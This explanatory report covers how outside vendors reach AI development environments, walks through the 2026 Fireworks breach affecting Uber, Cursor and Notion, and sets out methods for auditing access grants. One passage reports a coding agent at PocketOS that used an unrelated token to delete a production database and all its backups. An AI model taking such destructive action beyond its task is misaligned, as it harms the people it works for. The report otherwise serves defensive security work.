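# Third-party vendor access to AI development environments: auditing permissions and limiting supply-chain exposure

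## Which vendors reach into AI development, and by what routes

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models, applications and agents outsource much of the work. Outside firms write training data, test models before release, rent out the machines that models run on, store logs, and connect the finished product to other systems. A vendor here is any outside firm or contractor that supplies expertise, software or services and gains some access in doing so. An access grant is a single permission that the customer company gives to one vendor identity over one resource, such as a key to a storage folder, an account on a server, or an app's authorisation to read a mailbox.

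An attacker who breaks into a vendor can use whatever the vendor could use, and in the customer's logs the attacker's activity looks much like the vendor's normal work. David reports in *Fireworks AI Breach* (2026) that Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other businesses, found intruders using its credentials in October 2026, and that the code-editor company Cursor, the note-taking service Notion and Uber have each traced an incident to that break-in.

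### What an AI company keeps, and where

Software companies generally keep their development environment, where staff build, train, fine-tune and test, separate from their other systems. In an AI company, it holds datasets, source code and model weights, which are the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a full copy of the weights can run the model. The environment also holds evaluation jobs, which are programs that test a model and score its answers, and agent traces. An agent is a model that works through a task by calling tools such as a command line or a browser, and its trace is the stored record of the session, with the prompts, the tool calls and their outputs. The keys that let one system connect to another are scattered throughout the environment.

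The production environment serves live users and holds customer accounts, chat histories, payment records and the running model. Ideally, an intruder in the development environment cannot reach production. In AI work that separation tends to be weak, because real conversations show where a model fails, so engineers copy them into development for testing and for fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples). The copy is as sensitive as the original and usually less well protected.

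### Keys, roles, service accounts and OAuth grants

Access control establishes who is making a request and sets what that identity may do. The simplest device for both is a key, a secret string that a program sends with each request. An engineer might paste one into a training script's settings file so that the script can read a cloud storage folder, called a bucket. Many keys are static, meaning that they work for anyone who has a copy until someone revokes or replaces them.

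A role is a named set of permissions that a person or program takes on temporarily. A contractor who needs to inspect one dataset could take on a "dataset reader" role. The cloud provider would then issue a short-lived credential, a token that expires automatically, usually within minutes or hours. A thief who copied the token could use it only until it expired.

A service account is an identity for a program, such as a nightly job that copies test scores into a dashboard. Because the job runs unattended, it cannot enter a code from somebody's phone, so the account lacks the second check that protects staff logins.

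Vendors can also get access through an OAuth grant. OAuth is the standard behind the screen that asks whether to allow an app to use an account. An employee makes such a grant when she lets a meeting-notes app read her calendar. The app receives a token instead of her password, and the token may well keep working after she changes the password.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study for the British defence institute RUSI, describes one of the larger vendor incidents of 2025. Attackers stole the OAuth tokens of Drift, a chatbot from the sales-software firm Salesloft that companies had connected to their customer records at Salesforce. They used the tokens to copy large volumes of those records. According to Salesloft, the attackers were looking for more credentials: cloud access keys, passwords, and tokens for the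 data platform Snowflake. So a grant to a sales chatbot could lead to cloud accounts that had nothing to do with sales. A grant's reachable set, which is everything an attacker holding it could get to, including through credentials found on the way, can be far larger than the permission as written.

The standard answer is least privilege, the rule that an identity gets only the permissions its task needs, and only for as long as it needs them. The training script above would get a read-only credential for one bucket that expires when the run ends. The rule is widely accepted but hard to follow, because a missing permission stops somebody's work the same day, while a surplus one causes no trouble until a break-in. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) found that it took almost eight months to resolve half of the findings of weak passwords and misconfigured permissions in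 vendors' cloud accounts.

### Kinds of vendor

Domain experts and data suppliers provide the human knowledge used in training. Mercor, for example, recruits specialists in fields from medicine to literature to help produce training data, and its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Such a supplier learns what its customers are trying to teach their models, which is commercially sensitive even when no password is involved. Hurel and colleagues cite an Anthropic contractor that left a folder open to anyone. The folder contained guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning, and there was no evidence of malicious use.

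Evaluators test a model from outside, as do red teams, which play the attacker. METR measures how far a model can carry out substantial tasks, Apollo Research looks for models that covertly pursue goals of their own, and Irregular tests cyber abilities. The access they need varies widely, and Hurel and colleagues divide it into three levels. With black-box access, the evaluator sends queries and reads the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal data, such as the probabilities the model assigned to each word, and perhaps the right to fine-tune. White-box access includes the weights, the training data and the development documents. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models commits its signatories to give independent evaluators "sufficient access", but does not define the term.

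Inference and fine-tuning hosts, such as Fireworks, run trained models on their own machines to produce answers (inference) or adapt models there (fine-tuning). They receive prompts in bulk, often training data, and sometimes model weights.

Developers use tracing and evaluation tools to record what their agents did and score the results. Auditors can easily overlook these tools because a single engineer can start using one in an afternoon. Agent apps, such as coding assistants and office assistants, act inside the customer's accounts at an employee's request. Integrators are consultancies and contractors who build AI systems within the customer's environment. They commonly have broad permissions because nobody knows at the start of a project exactly what they will need.

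### Four routes in

How a vendor's access works matters more for limiting damage than what service the vendor provides. There are four main routes of access.

A vendor's staff or programs may log in to work inside the customer's systems, using an account or role the customer creates. Uber had built a cloud environment for Fireworks, and the attacker entered it with the vendor's valid credentials. Because the customer controls the login, it can require a second factor, restrict where logins come from and read its own logs.

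The vendor may instead store the customer's keys on its own systems so that its software can act for the customer elsewhere. Braintrust, a tracing and evaluation platform, kept the keys its customers use to call AI models. SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach* reports that in May 2026 attackers got into one of Braintrust's Amazon cloud accounts and probably reached those keys. Braintrust confirmed that one customer was affected, and three more reported suspicious spikes in their use of AI providers. It advised every customer to replace their keys because it could not rule out that others were affected. Jaime Blasco of Nudge Security told SecurityWeek that every tool of this sort becomes a "credential warehouse". His company competes for security budgets, but the description fits this case. Customers cannot see how the vendor stores their keys, but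 they can limit what each key gives access to and monitor the accounts those keys open.

On the third route, the customer sends data to the vendor, so nobody needs to enter the customer's systems to reach it. In the Fireworks incident, attackers read chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of Notion workspaces this way, according to Arghire (2026), in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack*. The customer's access controls no longer protect data once it has left. Sending less data and having the vendor delete it sooner are about the only protections that do not depend on the vendor's security.

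Finally, vendor code may run inside the customer's environment, as a software library, an editor extension or an agent. It then has the same permissions as the person or program running it, even if nobody thought of installing it as granting access. Mercor's 2026 breach, for instance, came through malicious code in LiteLLM, an open-source library for connecting applications to AI services.

Expert Insights' *Supply Chain Breaches Surge 60% To Hit Half Of All Incidents* (2026) reports that Verizon divides third-party breaches into three types: those involving a vendor in the software supply chain, a vendor hosting the victim's data, and a vendor connected to the victim's environment. The first two correspond to the routes of vendor code and data sent to vendors. "Connected" covers both logins and stored keys, which are better audited separately because a customer can require a second factor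 for a login but not for a static key in someone else's database. The boundary is blurred, since a vendor also has to store its login credentials somewhere.

The table gives the usual pattern. It is a rule of thumb, and individual contracts depart from it.

| Kind of vendor | Logs in | Holds the customer's keys | Receives data | Has code running inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain experts and data suppliers | Usual | Rare | Usual | Rare |
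| Evaluators and red teams | Sometimes | Usual (to query the model) | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Inference and fine-tuning hosts | Sometimes | Usual | Usual | Rare |
| Tracing and evaluation tools | Rare | Usual | Usual | Usual |
| Agent apps | Rare | Usual (often OAuth tokens) | Usual | Often |
| Integrators | Usual | Sometimes | Sometimes | Usual |

Few rows have only one route. The Drift attackers used two routes, stealing tokens from one vendor and then taking data that another vendor hosted.

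Vendors have their own suppliers, known as fourth parties, with which the customer has no contract and whose names it may not know. Greig reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026) that Fireworks suffered a second incident in October 2026, when criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted its research machines and reached customer data from there. That provider was a fourth party to Fireworks' customers, who could not inspect it or revoke its access. They could only ask Fireworks about it and limit what data Fireworks held.

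### What is particular to AI work

Much of this applies to any company that buys software, but AI developers also have some habits that make a vendor's access more useful to a thief.

Agent traces collect secrets by accident. A coding agent investigating why a program won't start may open the settings file, print its values, and try a connection with one of them, and the trace records every step, including any password. Developers keep traces to find faults and train the next version, and they pass them to tracing tools and model hosts as if they were ordinary logs. Fireworks held a key to a storage bucket at Cursor that contained such traces, with unredacted credentials. An ordinary program's log can also leak a password, but developers choose what the program logs, whereas nobody chooses in advance what an agent will read.

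A typical evaluation job fetches test questions from storage, sends them to the model under test and perhaps to a rival's model for comparison, passes the answers to another model for grading, and writes the scores to a database. Each step can require its own credential, and a vendor that runs the job holds them all. Keys to AI models also have resale value. According to Arghire (2026), in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*, hackers have been stealing them for "LLM-jacking", which means running one's own work on a large language model at someone else's expense. LLM-jacking would cause spikes in usage like those Braintrust's customers noticed.

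Access to an unreleased model is worth stealing even if it exposes no customer records. Evaluators may see a model before its developer has finished the safety measures. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Revoking access doesn't recover a copied file. Query access is much safer, but someone who can send a model enough questions can train an imitation on the answers. Hurel and colleagues rate that risk as medium, and the risk that someone will use query access to try to bypass a model's safety controls as high. They based the ratings partly on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and call them indicative.

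Finally, agents act with delegated permissions. An employee who connects an agent to a code repository and a cloud account gives it her own access rights, which it can combine in ways she did not foresee. Aviatrix, a cloud-security company, summarises a case from April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. A coding agent was working in a staging environment, a test copy of the live system, when it encountered a credential mismatch. It used an unrelated token to delete the production database and all its backups in nine seconds. No attacker was involved. PocketOS had separated staging from production, but this did not protect the production data because the agent could reach a token with permission to delete it.

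Outsiders can also attack the company that makes an agent. The Stack reports that the April 2026 breach of the web-hosting company Vercel came through an agent app called Context.ai. The intelligence firm Hudson Rock believes the breach began with malware on the machine of a Context.ai employee, whose browser history showed downloads of cheats for the game Roblox. Hudson Rock says it examined data from the machine, but it infers the link to the breach from timing, because it knows of no other compromise of Context.ai in that period.

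### How often breaches involve a third party

The most quoted figure is from Verizon's 2026 study, which found that third parties had a part in 48% of breaches, up from 30% a year earlier. The year before that, the share was 15%, according to Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025). Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if it ends in the confirmed disclosure of data to someone unauthorised. The 2026 study covers more than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries between 1 November 2024 and 31 October 2025. Its cases come from police forces, forensic firms, law firms, insurers and Verizon's own investigators, so they are incidents that came to somebody's professional attention rather than a random sample of companies.

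"Third party" is also a broad category here. As Munera explains in *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026), the software supply-chain type includes attacks through a flaw in a product the victim uses. A breach at a firm that was slow to patch a purchased program can therefore count toward the 48%, even if the firm never gave the maker a login or a key. Software flaws rose from 20% to 31% of first points of entry in the same year, so some of the increase in third-party breaches probably reflects unpatched software. The 48% is best read as an upper limit on the share of breaches that came through a vendor's login, a stored key or a vendor's copy of the data. The third-party share ranges from 32% in healthcare to 61% in manufacturing, with no separate category for AI developers.

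IBM (2026) is more directly relevant but has a smaller sample. The Ponemon Institute studied 602 organisations for it that had suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. More than 20% reported a breach aimed at AI models or applications. The most common causes were compromised APIs (the interfaces through which programs call one another), applications or plug-ins, and cloud misconfigurations, with each of these two categories at 27%. A fifth of 602 is about 120 organisations, so if those percentages refer only to the AI breaches, each represents a few dozen cases. Some of the compromised interfaces will have belonged to vendors and some to the victims.

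The same study found that 92% of the firms with an AI-related incident had inadequate access controls, as Joos reports in *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls* (2026). That figure is hard to interpret without the matching one for firms that had no such incident. If nine in ten of those firms also have poor controls, which would surprise few people who audit them, then the problem is industry-wide and the figure does little to explain why these particular firms were hit.

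## How the 2026 Fireworks breach reached Uber, Cursor and Notion

The Fireworks incidents of October 2026 show more clearly than survey percentages how a break-in at a vendor becomes a loss for its customers, because three customers published accounts of what they lost. Across the incidents, the attackers used all four routes of access: the vendor's login at Uber, a key from Cursor, data that Notion had sent, and code planted on the machines of Cursor's own users. Nearly all the evidence comes from the companies themselves, and each has an interest in downplaying its own part.

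### Two break-ins at the vendor

Fireworks was a well-known supplier that a careful buyer could well have accepted. It has more than 10,000 customers, and investors valued it at $17.5 billion in July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story.

On 6 October Fireworks found that someone was misusing its internal credentials. The intruder had reached the environment variables of evaluation jobs in a limited number of customer accounts. Environment variables are named values that a program reads from the system it runs on, and developers often use them to supply keys. The exposed variables included keys and tokens that customers had stored with Fireworks as secrets. In its first bulletin, as David summarises it, Fireworks said it had no evidence that the intruder had touched customers'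 models, datasets, training data or inference traffic.

By 9 November, Fireworks had found more exposed data. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of the updated bulletin, lists invoices, account balances and usage records and, for a small number of customers, parts of datasets and unfinished model weights. Fireworks still reported no sign that anyone had read inference traffic.

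The update also gave dates for the second break-in, which came through the cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. The provider had a security incident on 23 October. The next day, the intruder used the provider to reach Fireworks' development machines and ran an unauthorised workload, which exposed more customer data. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the breach included tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data. Fireworks detected the second intrusion the day it happened and has seen no successful intrusion into its customer-facing systems since 25 October.

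Fireworks has not explained how it lost the credentials, so nobody outside the company can name the control that would have stopped the first break-in. 杨 reports that Fireworks replaced the affected credentials and service accounts, removed surplus high-level permissions, and blocked the attacker from creating new credentials. Some accounts therefore probably had more access than they needed, though this inference is weak because companies tend to tighten everything during a forensic investigation.

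The second break-in is easier to diagnose. Research machines on another company's cloud could reach customer data, and blocking that access would have limited the loss. This is also an inference, though Fireworks has since moved one group of training jobs to an isolated environment with extra network and storage protection.

### Uber: storage built for the vendor

On 7 October, a day after Fireworks found the misuse, someone used the vendor's credentials to enter Uber's purpose-built storage environment. The attacker got images of driver's licences and the text extracted from them, including names, home addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers. In a Texas filing on 13 November, Uber reported that 149,346 people were affected nationally, according to Cyberattaque.org's *Uber : les données sensibles de près de 150 000 personnes exposées* (2026). These people had worked through Uber's platforms,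 and there is no indication that the breach affected passengers.

Uber did not name the vendor in its notice. *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen in Data Breach* (Sriram, 2026) credits the news site TechCrunch with identifying it as Fireworks. The dates support this because Uber's vendor reported stolen internal credentials on 9 October, the day Fireworks published its first bulletin about such a theft.

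In its notice to Iowa's attorney general, Uber said that its own cloud security team supervised the environment and had monitoring in place. No alert went off because the attacker used valid credentials and access paths that Uber had already approved for the vendor. CyberSec24's *Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver’s License Records* (2026) reports that Uber also found the credentials did not open any of its other systems. Giving the vendor a separate environment therefore limited the damage, but it did not protect the licence records stored there.

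Uber has explained why its monitoring failed but has not named a control that would have worked. One candidate is a network restriction that accepts the credentials only from the vendor's addresses. This would have stopped a thief connecting from elsewhere but not one working from inside Fireworks' machines, and Uber has not published where the connection came from. Oversight Institute's *Valid Credentials Beat Your Cloud Alerts*, a commentary for people who assess vendors, recommends watching for bulk downloads and for access at odd hours or from new locations.

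The same commentary raises the question of whether a vendor needs original identity documents at all, or needs to keep them after processing. The stolen data included both the licence images and the text taken from them, which suggests that the vendor's job involved reading the licences. If so, the vendor needed each image only briefly, and deleting images once a model had read them would have left far fewer for the attacker to copy. Uber has not described the job, so both the vendor's task and the proposed remedy are guesses.

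### Cursor: from one key to a tampered extension

Cursor's chain is the longest and best documented of the three. The company described it on 13 November in *An update on our recent security incident*.

Fireworks exposed a key that Cursor had issued to it for a shared storage bucket, and the attacker used the key to copy data from the bucket. Neither company has said where Fireworks kept the key, but the evaluation-job secrets are an obvious candidate, since customers stored credentials of this kind there. Cursor has since expanded network restrictions across its service providers, "where possible", so that a stolen credential won't work outside its intended location. Cursor lists this as a repair, but it is an inference that the restriction would have stopped this theft, and it might not stop a thief who uses the key from inside the vendor's network.

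The key gave the attacker read-only access to the shared bucket, which was enough to copy its contents but not to alter them. The bucket held a limited set of agent traces, mostly from 2025, that Cursor had permission to use for training. They came from sessions outside Privacy Mode, a setting for users who do not want Cursor to train on their work. By October 2026 most of the traces were at least nine months old, so a rule that removed them from the bucket after a few months would have left little to steal. This is an inference, since Cursor does not list such a rule among its repairs, and it assumes that Fireworks no longer needed the older traces.

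Only a small number of the traces contained unredacted credentials. Cursor reports that the breach exposed traces for fewer than 0.05% of users outside Privacy Mode and API credentials for less than 0.01% of customers, but it gives no absolute numbers. These percentages are a fair measure of the share of customers who lost data, but not of how far the attacker could go, because a single working credential can be enough to open the next system.

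The evidence for redaction is stronger than for any other control in this case. Cursor acknowledges that the credentials were unredacted. It has added secret scanning, which searches stored text for strings that look like keys, to all its code repositories and extended it to other internal data. Short-lived credentials would probably have worked too, because they would have become useless within hours of the agent's session. If the credentials that worked came from the 2025 traces, they had stayed valid for nine months or more, but Cursor has not said how old they were.

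The attacker used those credentials to get into some of the SaaS tools (software rented and used over the internet) that Cursor uses internally. The attacker found archived source code that was not in production, support records and emails, usage figures, contact details and summaries of some agent conversations. The tools also held credentials that users had sent to Cursor's support team, so a customer who never had a trace in the bucket could still have had a key stolen. Cursor has not named the tools or explained what the first credentials allowed. Narrower permissions would presumably have limited what the attacker could reach, and the network restrictions that Cursor has since added might have kept the attacker out, but both points are inferences.

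On 29 October the attacker used another credential, taken from the data in an internal system, to tamper with software that Cursor distributes. Developers add features to Cursor's editor by installing extensions from its marketplace, including one for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Cursor gets such extensions from a public registry called Open VSX and serves them from a cache of stored copies. The attacker put altered copies of the Claude Code extension directly into the cache, and these were never in the registry.

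Checking each cached file against the registry's original before serving it would have caught the switch. Barring any single stored credential from overwriting software that thousands of developers install might also have prevented it. Cursor doesn't report either point as a finding, but it did verify the other extensions afterwards and rebuild the marketplace store.

The altered extension was available from about 2:27 am to 1:35 pm Pacific time, or roughly 11 hours. Cursor says at most 5,000 users requested the affected copies, and fewer may have been infected. Cursor's *Security notice*, published that day, says the extension collected details from users' machines, such as the user's name, the operating system and the names (not the values) of environment variables, then tried to give the attacker a permanent way to log in remotely.

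That last step mostly failed because it needed administrator rights, which the extension lacked on most machines, and because the attacker's code contained errors. The extension still left behind the attacker's login key and background scripts that keep running after the user uninstalls the extension. In this first notice, Cursor named one malicious version, 2.1.313. Two weeks later it added 2.1.312, so a company that had searched only for 2.1.313 could have missed some affected machines.

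Cursor also published a list of what the attacker did not reach:

- prompts and code from users in Privacy Mode, and customers' code repositories
- data and live traffic that users are now sending to Cursor, including active inference requests
- the production systems that run Cursor
- the Cursor app, its official updates and the keys that sign its releases
- Cursor's other products, including its cloud agents for customer teams
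- all other extensions, and plugins from the separate Cursor Marketplace

The entry on production systems is debatable because the attacker wrote to the extension cache, which served live users and so was a production system in the ordinary sense. The entry on the app is more convincing because Cursor explains that it ships the app from a separate code-hosting system, which the attacker never accessed. If the stolen credentials had also worked there, the attacker might have been able to tamper with the editor itself.

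### Notion: transcripts already at the vendor

Notion used Fireworks as a general host for open-weight models in its product and to run a model that sorted users' AI chats by type. The sorting fed Insights, a feature that helps customers understand their own use of AI. Notion (2026) reports in its advisory that the exposed data included chat transcripts from the Insights work, affecting fewer than 1% of workspaces.

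For the vast majority of those workspaces, the transcripts had no label showing who wrote them or which workspace they came from. They also left out the results of tool calls, which often contain passwords. But they included anything a user typed into the chat, and Notion has advised affected customers to replace any password or key they pasted in.

Fireworks' zero-data-retention policy did not cover the Notion transcripts by default. 杨 reports that the default applies to live inference and two other products, and Fireworks has found no leak from those. The transcripts were in a dataset, which a vendor has to store to process. Deleting each batch once the classification job had finished would have reduced the loss. This is an inference, because Notion does not say which control was missing, but on 4 November it deleted everything it still had at Fireworks.

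### When each customer knew

The published dates compare as follows.

| | Uber | Cursor | Notion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker reached the data | 7 October | Not published | Not published |
| Vendor told the customer | 9 October | Not published | 2 November, evening |
| Customer disconnected the vendor | 9 October | Not published | By the morning of 3 November |
| Customer learned that personal or customer data was involved | 13 October | Not published | 6 November (possible), 8 November (confirmed) |
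| Customer began telling those affected | 10 November | 30 October | 9 November |

Fireworks told Uber three days after finding the misuse, and Notion after 27 days, which was nine days after the second break-in. The longer delay may have been due to the forensic work needed to learn that Notion's data was involved, rather than neglect. Both customers disconnected within about half a day of the call, or at least by the next morning. This was too late for Uber, because the attacker had been in two days earlier. Uber might have closed the storage environment in time if Fireworks had warned every customer on 6 October, before it knew whose data was at risk. This is speculation, since the attacker could also have got in earlier without anyone noticing.

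Cursor says it deactivated the vendor's key after its monitoring identified unauthorised activity, so the key was still active at that point. On 13 November, Cursor described its investigation as two weeks old. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the key still worked for some time after 9 October, when Fireworks announced that an intruder had reached customers' stored secrets. If the copying took place in that interval, replacing every key that Fireworks held on the day of the bulletin would have stopped the attack at its first step. Cursor's column doesn't give the date of the copying or of Fireworks' warning to Cursor, so an outsider cannot tell whether Cursor had that chance.

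First reports also tended to be too narrow. Fireworks initially had no evidence of access to datasets but later found it. On 2 November it told Notion about a small set of data, which proved to be synthetic test material. Four days later it said customer data might be involved. Notion had already disconnected by then "out of an abundance of caution", which was the right decision even though it was based on wrong information. A customer that waits for a vendor to confirm a loss before cutting access will sometimes wait too long.

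The people whose data leaked waited longest to be notified. Uber established on 13 October that the attacker had accessed personal information, and it began notifying drivers and couriers four weeks later. Notion told its affected customers the day after it received the final dataset. Uber's task was harder because it had to identify individuals in many states and prepare formal notices.

### The reported motive and the open questions

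Fireworks attributes the attack to a criminal group that wanted to profit from LLM-jacking by reselling access to AI models. Google's security researchers had described the trade a week earlier in *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026). Some groups specialise in breaking in, then hand the stolen access to others to sell. Greig quotes the researchers as reporting fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and totals of up to $1 million at some organisations before anyone revoked the access.

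Fireworks made the attribution itself, and Bot Mutiny says in *Uber Says Its Drivers' Licenses Were Stolen From an AI Vendor* (2026) that it could not check the claim. The motive fits the first break-in well, since the secrets in evaluation jobs would include keys to AI models. It could also explain the tampered extension, because developers' machines are likely to hold more keys. It does not explain the copying of driver's licences, although a thief may take whatever a credential gives access to. Cursor and Notion both report copied data, and Cursor also reports a tampered extension, but neither reports fraudulent bills.

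How Fireworks lost the first credentials is still unknown. Malware on an employee's laptop, a key left in a code repository or a dishonest insider could have exposed them. Each would require a different defence, so customers cannot yet check whether Fireworks has put the right one in place.

David also notes that no one has established that a single intrusion caused all three customers' losses. Judging by its date, Uber's loss came from the first break-in. Notion learned of its loss after the second break-in, but Fireworks now reports that the first also exposed datasets, so Notion's transcripts could have been taken in either. Cursor's key could also have been taken in either. The number of attackers is unclear too. Fireworks's update refers to "the unauthorized third party" when describing the second break-in, as if it were the same intruder, but Claims Journal reports that the company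 gave no information about who was responsible for that break-in.

Whether the two break-ins were linked matters to any customer thinking of reconnecting. If the intruder got into the cloud provider with something stolen from Fireworks in early October, the first clean-up was incomplete. If the provider was breached independently, the weakness lay with the provider, a fourth party to the customer.

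## Listing every vendor grant and what it can reach

Uber, Cursor and Notion all knew that Fireworks was a supplier, so each knew whom to disconnect. But companies also give outside firms access without realising it, so the first step in controlling vendor access is to list every access grant. The purchasing department's vendor list misses most of them. It shows a contract once, though engineers may have issued a dozen keys under it, and it omits free apps that employees connected to their work accounts.

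### Vercel and the app it never bought

Context.ai, the agent app behind Vercel's April 2026 breach, was released in June 2025 as an "AI Office Suite". Its agents built documents and could act in a user's other applications. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), Vercel was not a customer, but at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted the app "Allow All" permissions. Vercel's settings in Google Workspace, its email and document system, appear to have let the employee do so.

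In March 2026, an intruder got into Context.ai's Amazon cloud environment and probably took OAuth tokens belonging to users of its suite, though Context.ai learned of the theft only in April. According to Vercel (2026), the attacker took over a Vercel employee's Google account, then the employee's Vercel account, and used it to enter a Vercel environment and decrypt customers' environment variables. Customers who had no dealings with Context.ai therefore had to replace the credentials they stored with Vercel. Vercel has not published how many customers were affected, and it closed the incident on 16 October.

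Context.ai has an obvious interest in stressing Vercel's settings. Vercel confirms that an employee used the tool but does not discuss the settings. iTnews' *Cloud deployment firm Vercel breached, advises secrets rotation* describes the platform as integrated with Vercel's environment. That would suggest the company deployed it deliberately, but neither company's statement supports this. The step from the Google account to the Vercel account is also unexplained. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) lists single sign-on, credentials found in email or files, and another connected tool as possible routes.

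The research firm Forrester, in *Not A Vendor, Still A Breach*, blames a "definition gap" in which companies count a firm as a third party only if they pay it. Forrester would count any outside application that can read company data, and would look for them in OAuth and sign-on logs. Those logs would have shown Context.ai but would not show a key that an engineer emailed to a contractor, so an inventory needs more sources than Forrester lists.

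### Where to look

Contracts and invoices are still a sensible place to start, as the UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends in *Mapping your supply chain*. But even a list of contracts is hard to get right. EU financial firms have to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. In a 2024 trial with almost 1,000 firms, only 6.5% of the registers passed every data check (ESMA, 2024), although half of the rest failed fewer than 5 of the 116 checks. The official templates, in the EBA's *Implementing Technical Standards to establish the templates for the register of information*, cover contractual arrangements, so even a perfect register could omit an app like Context.ai's.

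The company's single sign-on system lists the applications that staff open with their work login, including some the company never bought. It doesn't list applications that staff log into with a separate password.

Each platform has its own list of OAuth grants. In Google Workspace, administrators can find it under "accessed apps" in the API controls. According to Google's help pages, the list shows how many people use each app and which services it has requested, such as Gmail or Drive, and administrators can download it as a spreadsheet. New apps typically take a day or two to appear. By default, staff can sign in to any third-party app, and the app can request any of the user's Google data, so a company that has never changed this setting will probably have a long list.

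Searching that list by client ID, the app's unique identifier, is safer than searching by name. Vercel published one ID for administrators to check. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Jaime Blasco of Nudge Security later found a second ID in Context.ai's browser extension, which gave read access to a user's Drive files. A company that checked only for the first ID could have missed the second grant.

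Employees' personal AI agents are harder to find. According to The Hacker News' *Bring Your Own Agent* (2026), they can get into work applications through passwords and API keys as well as OAuth grants, and they don't appear in the consoles companies use to manage official agents. An agent that logs in with its user's password may look just like the user in the logs. The practical remedy is to ask staff what they use, without threatening punishment.

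Cloud accounts need a separate check. On Amazon Web Services (AWS), a role has a trust policy, which names the outside identities that may use it, and a permissions policy, which sets what they can do, as AWS explains in *Refine permissions for externally accessible roles using IAM Access Analyzer*. IAM Access Analyzer, a free AWS tool, reads these policies and reports each resource that an outside account can use. However, AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer findings* explains that the tool treats every identity inside the company's own organisation as trusted. If an engineer creates a user in the company's account and gives the user's key to a vendor, the tool reports no external access.

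IAM Access Analyzer for S3 lists storage buckets that the company shares with other AWS accounts. Auditors should also check its list of public buckets, which can include a bucket if the company has delegated access through another account's access point, according to AWS's *Reviewing bucket access using IAM Access Analyzer for S3*.

Vendors may store API keys to a company's own systems and to its accounts at other vendors. OpenCode, a coding tool, disclosed in October 2026 that a breach of its console may have exposed the AI provider keys of 1.4% of its users, according to The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026). The AI provider's console will show that the key exists, but probably not that OpenCode has a copy, so somebody has to record where each key went, preferably on the day it is issued. Issuing a separate key to each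 vendor makes the list much easier to reconstruct.

Build systems, which compile, test and deploy software, store credentials for nearly everything they touch. In *Taming the Attack Graph*, Crandell (2025) calls any such place a "credential watering hole" and also lists password vaults, shared files, wikis and ticketing systems. Crandell describes an authorised test attack that used one. Testers who had taken over an administrator's token at the code host GitHub found alerts there from a service that warns of leaked secrets. The alerts contained the secrets in plain text. Some still worked, and one gave the testers access to the part of Google's cloud they were after.

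Chat channels shared with vendors belong on the list because people paste keys and files into them, and a contractor may remain a guest long after the project ends. The chat service's administrator can list guests and outside organisations.

Lastly, staff machines run editor extensions and agent tool servers. A tool server is a small program, often built to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), that gives an agent tools such as a database connection. CrowdStrike sells software that it says finds both extensions and tool servers automatically. A small company can get much of the same information by collecting its editors' and agents' settings files.

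### What to record

Each grant needs its own record, because one vendor may have several grants with different owners and expiry dates. The table shows the record for one grant at Pellwick, an invented company that builds an agent to read insurance claims and draft decisions for insurers' staff. The grant is a key that lets Pellwick's tracing tool call an outside AI model to grade the agent's answers.

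| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | Pellwick's head of evaluation, by name |
| Purpose | Grading the agent's answers |
| Identity | The tracing vendor's grading service |
| Resource | Pellwick's account with a model provider |
| Permissions | Call any model, with no spending limit |
| Credential type | Static key ending in 7Q4F |
| Expiry | None |
| Last use | 3 December 2026 |
| Data held by the vendor | Agent traces since January 2026, including claim text |
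| Fourth parties | The vendor's cloud host and login service |

The owner should be a current employee who can say whether the vendor needs the grant. Listing a team, such as "the platform team", tends to leave no one responsible. For last use, AWS sells a check that reports roles, keys and permissions unused within a chosen period. A long-unused key is an easy candidate for removal, but the vendor may still have data it copied earlier, so the record has a separate field for data.

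The fourth-party field is usually the hardest to fill. Context.ai's agents acted in users' applications through another company's service, which Context.ai does not name. The NCSC suggests writing a right to this information into contracts and deciding in advance how far down the supply chain to go. For most companies, going more than one level below the vendor is probably not worth the effort.

The finished inventory would be very useful to an attacker. The NCSC advises keeping it in a secure store with controlled access. The inventory should never contain full secrets, only enough of each key's characters to tell it from the others.

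### Computing the reachable set

Microsoft's *Defenders think in lists. Attackers think in graphs* points out that an inventory doesn't show how one item leads to another. A graph shows these connections as arrows between nodes. The nodes are accounts, machines, data stores and applications, and an arrow from one to another means that an attacker who controls the first can get into the second.

Arrows can come from permissions or from exposed credentials, such as a password in a log. Single sign-on adds arrows that people rarely think of as grants. SpecterOps' *The Clean Source Principle and the Future of Identity Security* (2025) gives the example of a company whose staff log in to GitHub through Microsoft's Entra, which copies its users from an older directory. Anyone who takes over an account in the older directory may be able to reach the company's code.

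The search for a grant's reachable set follows these arrows:

1. Write down everything the grant opens directly.
2. Take one item from the list and add whatever its permissions open.
3. Look inside the same item for credentials, and add whatever each of them opens.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every item, including the new ones, until nothing new turns up.

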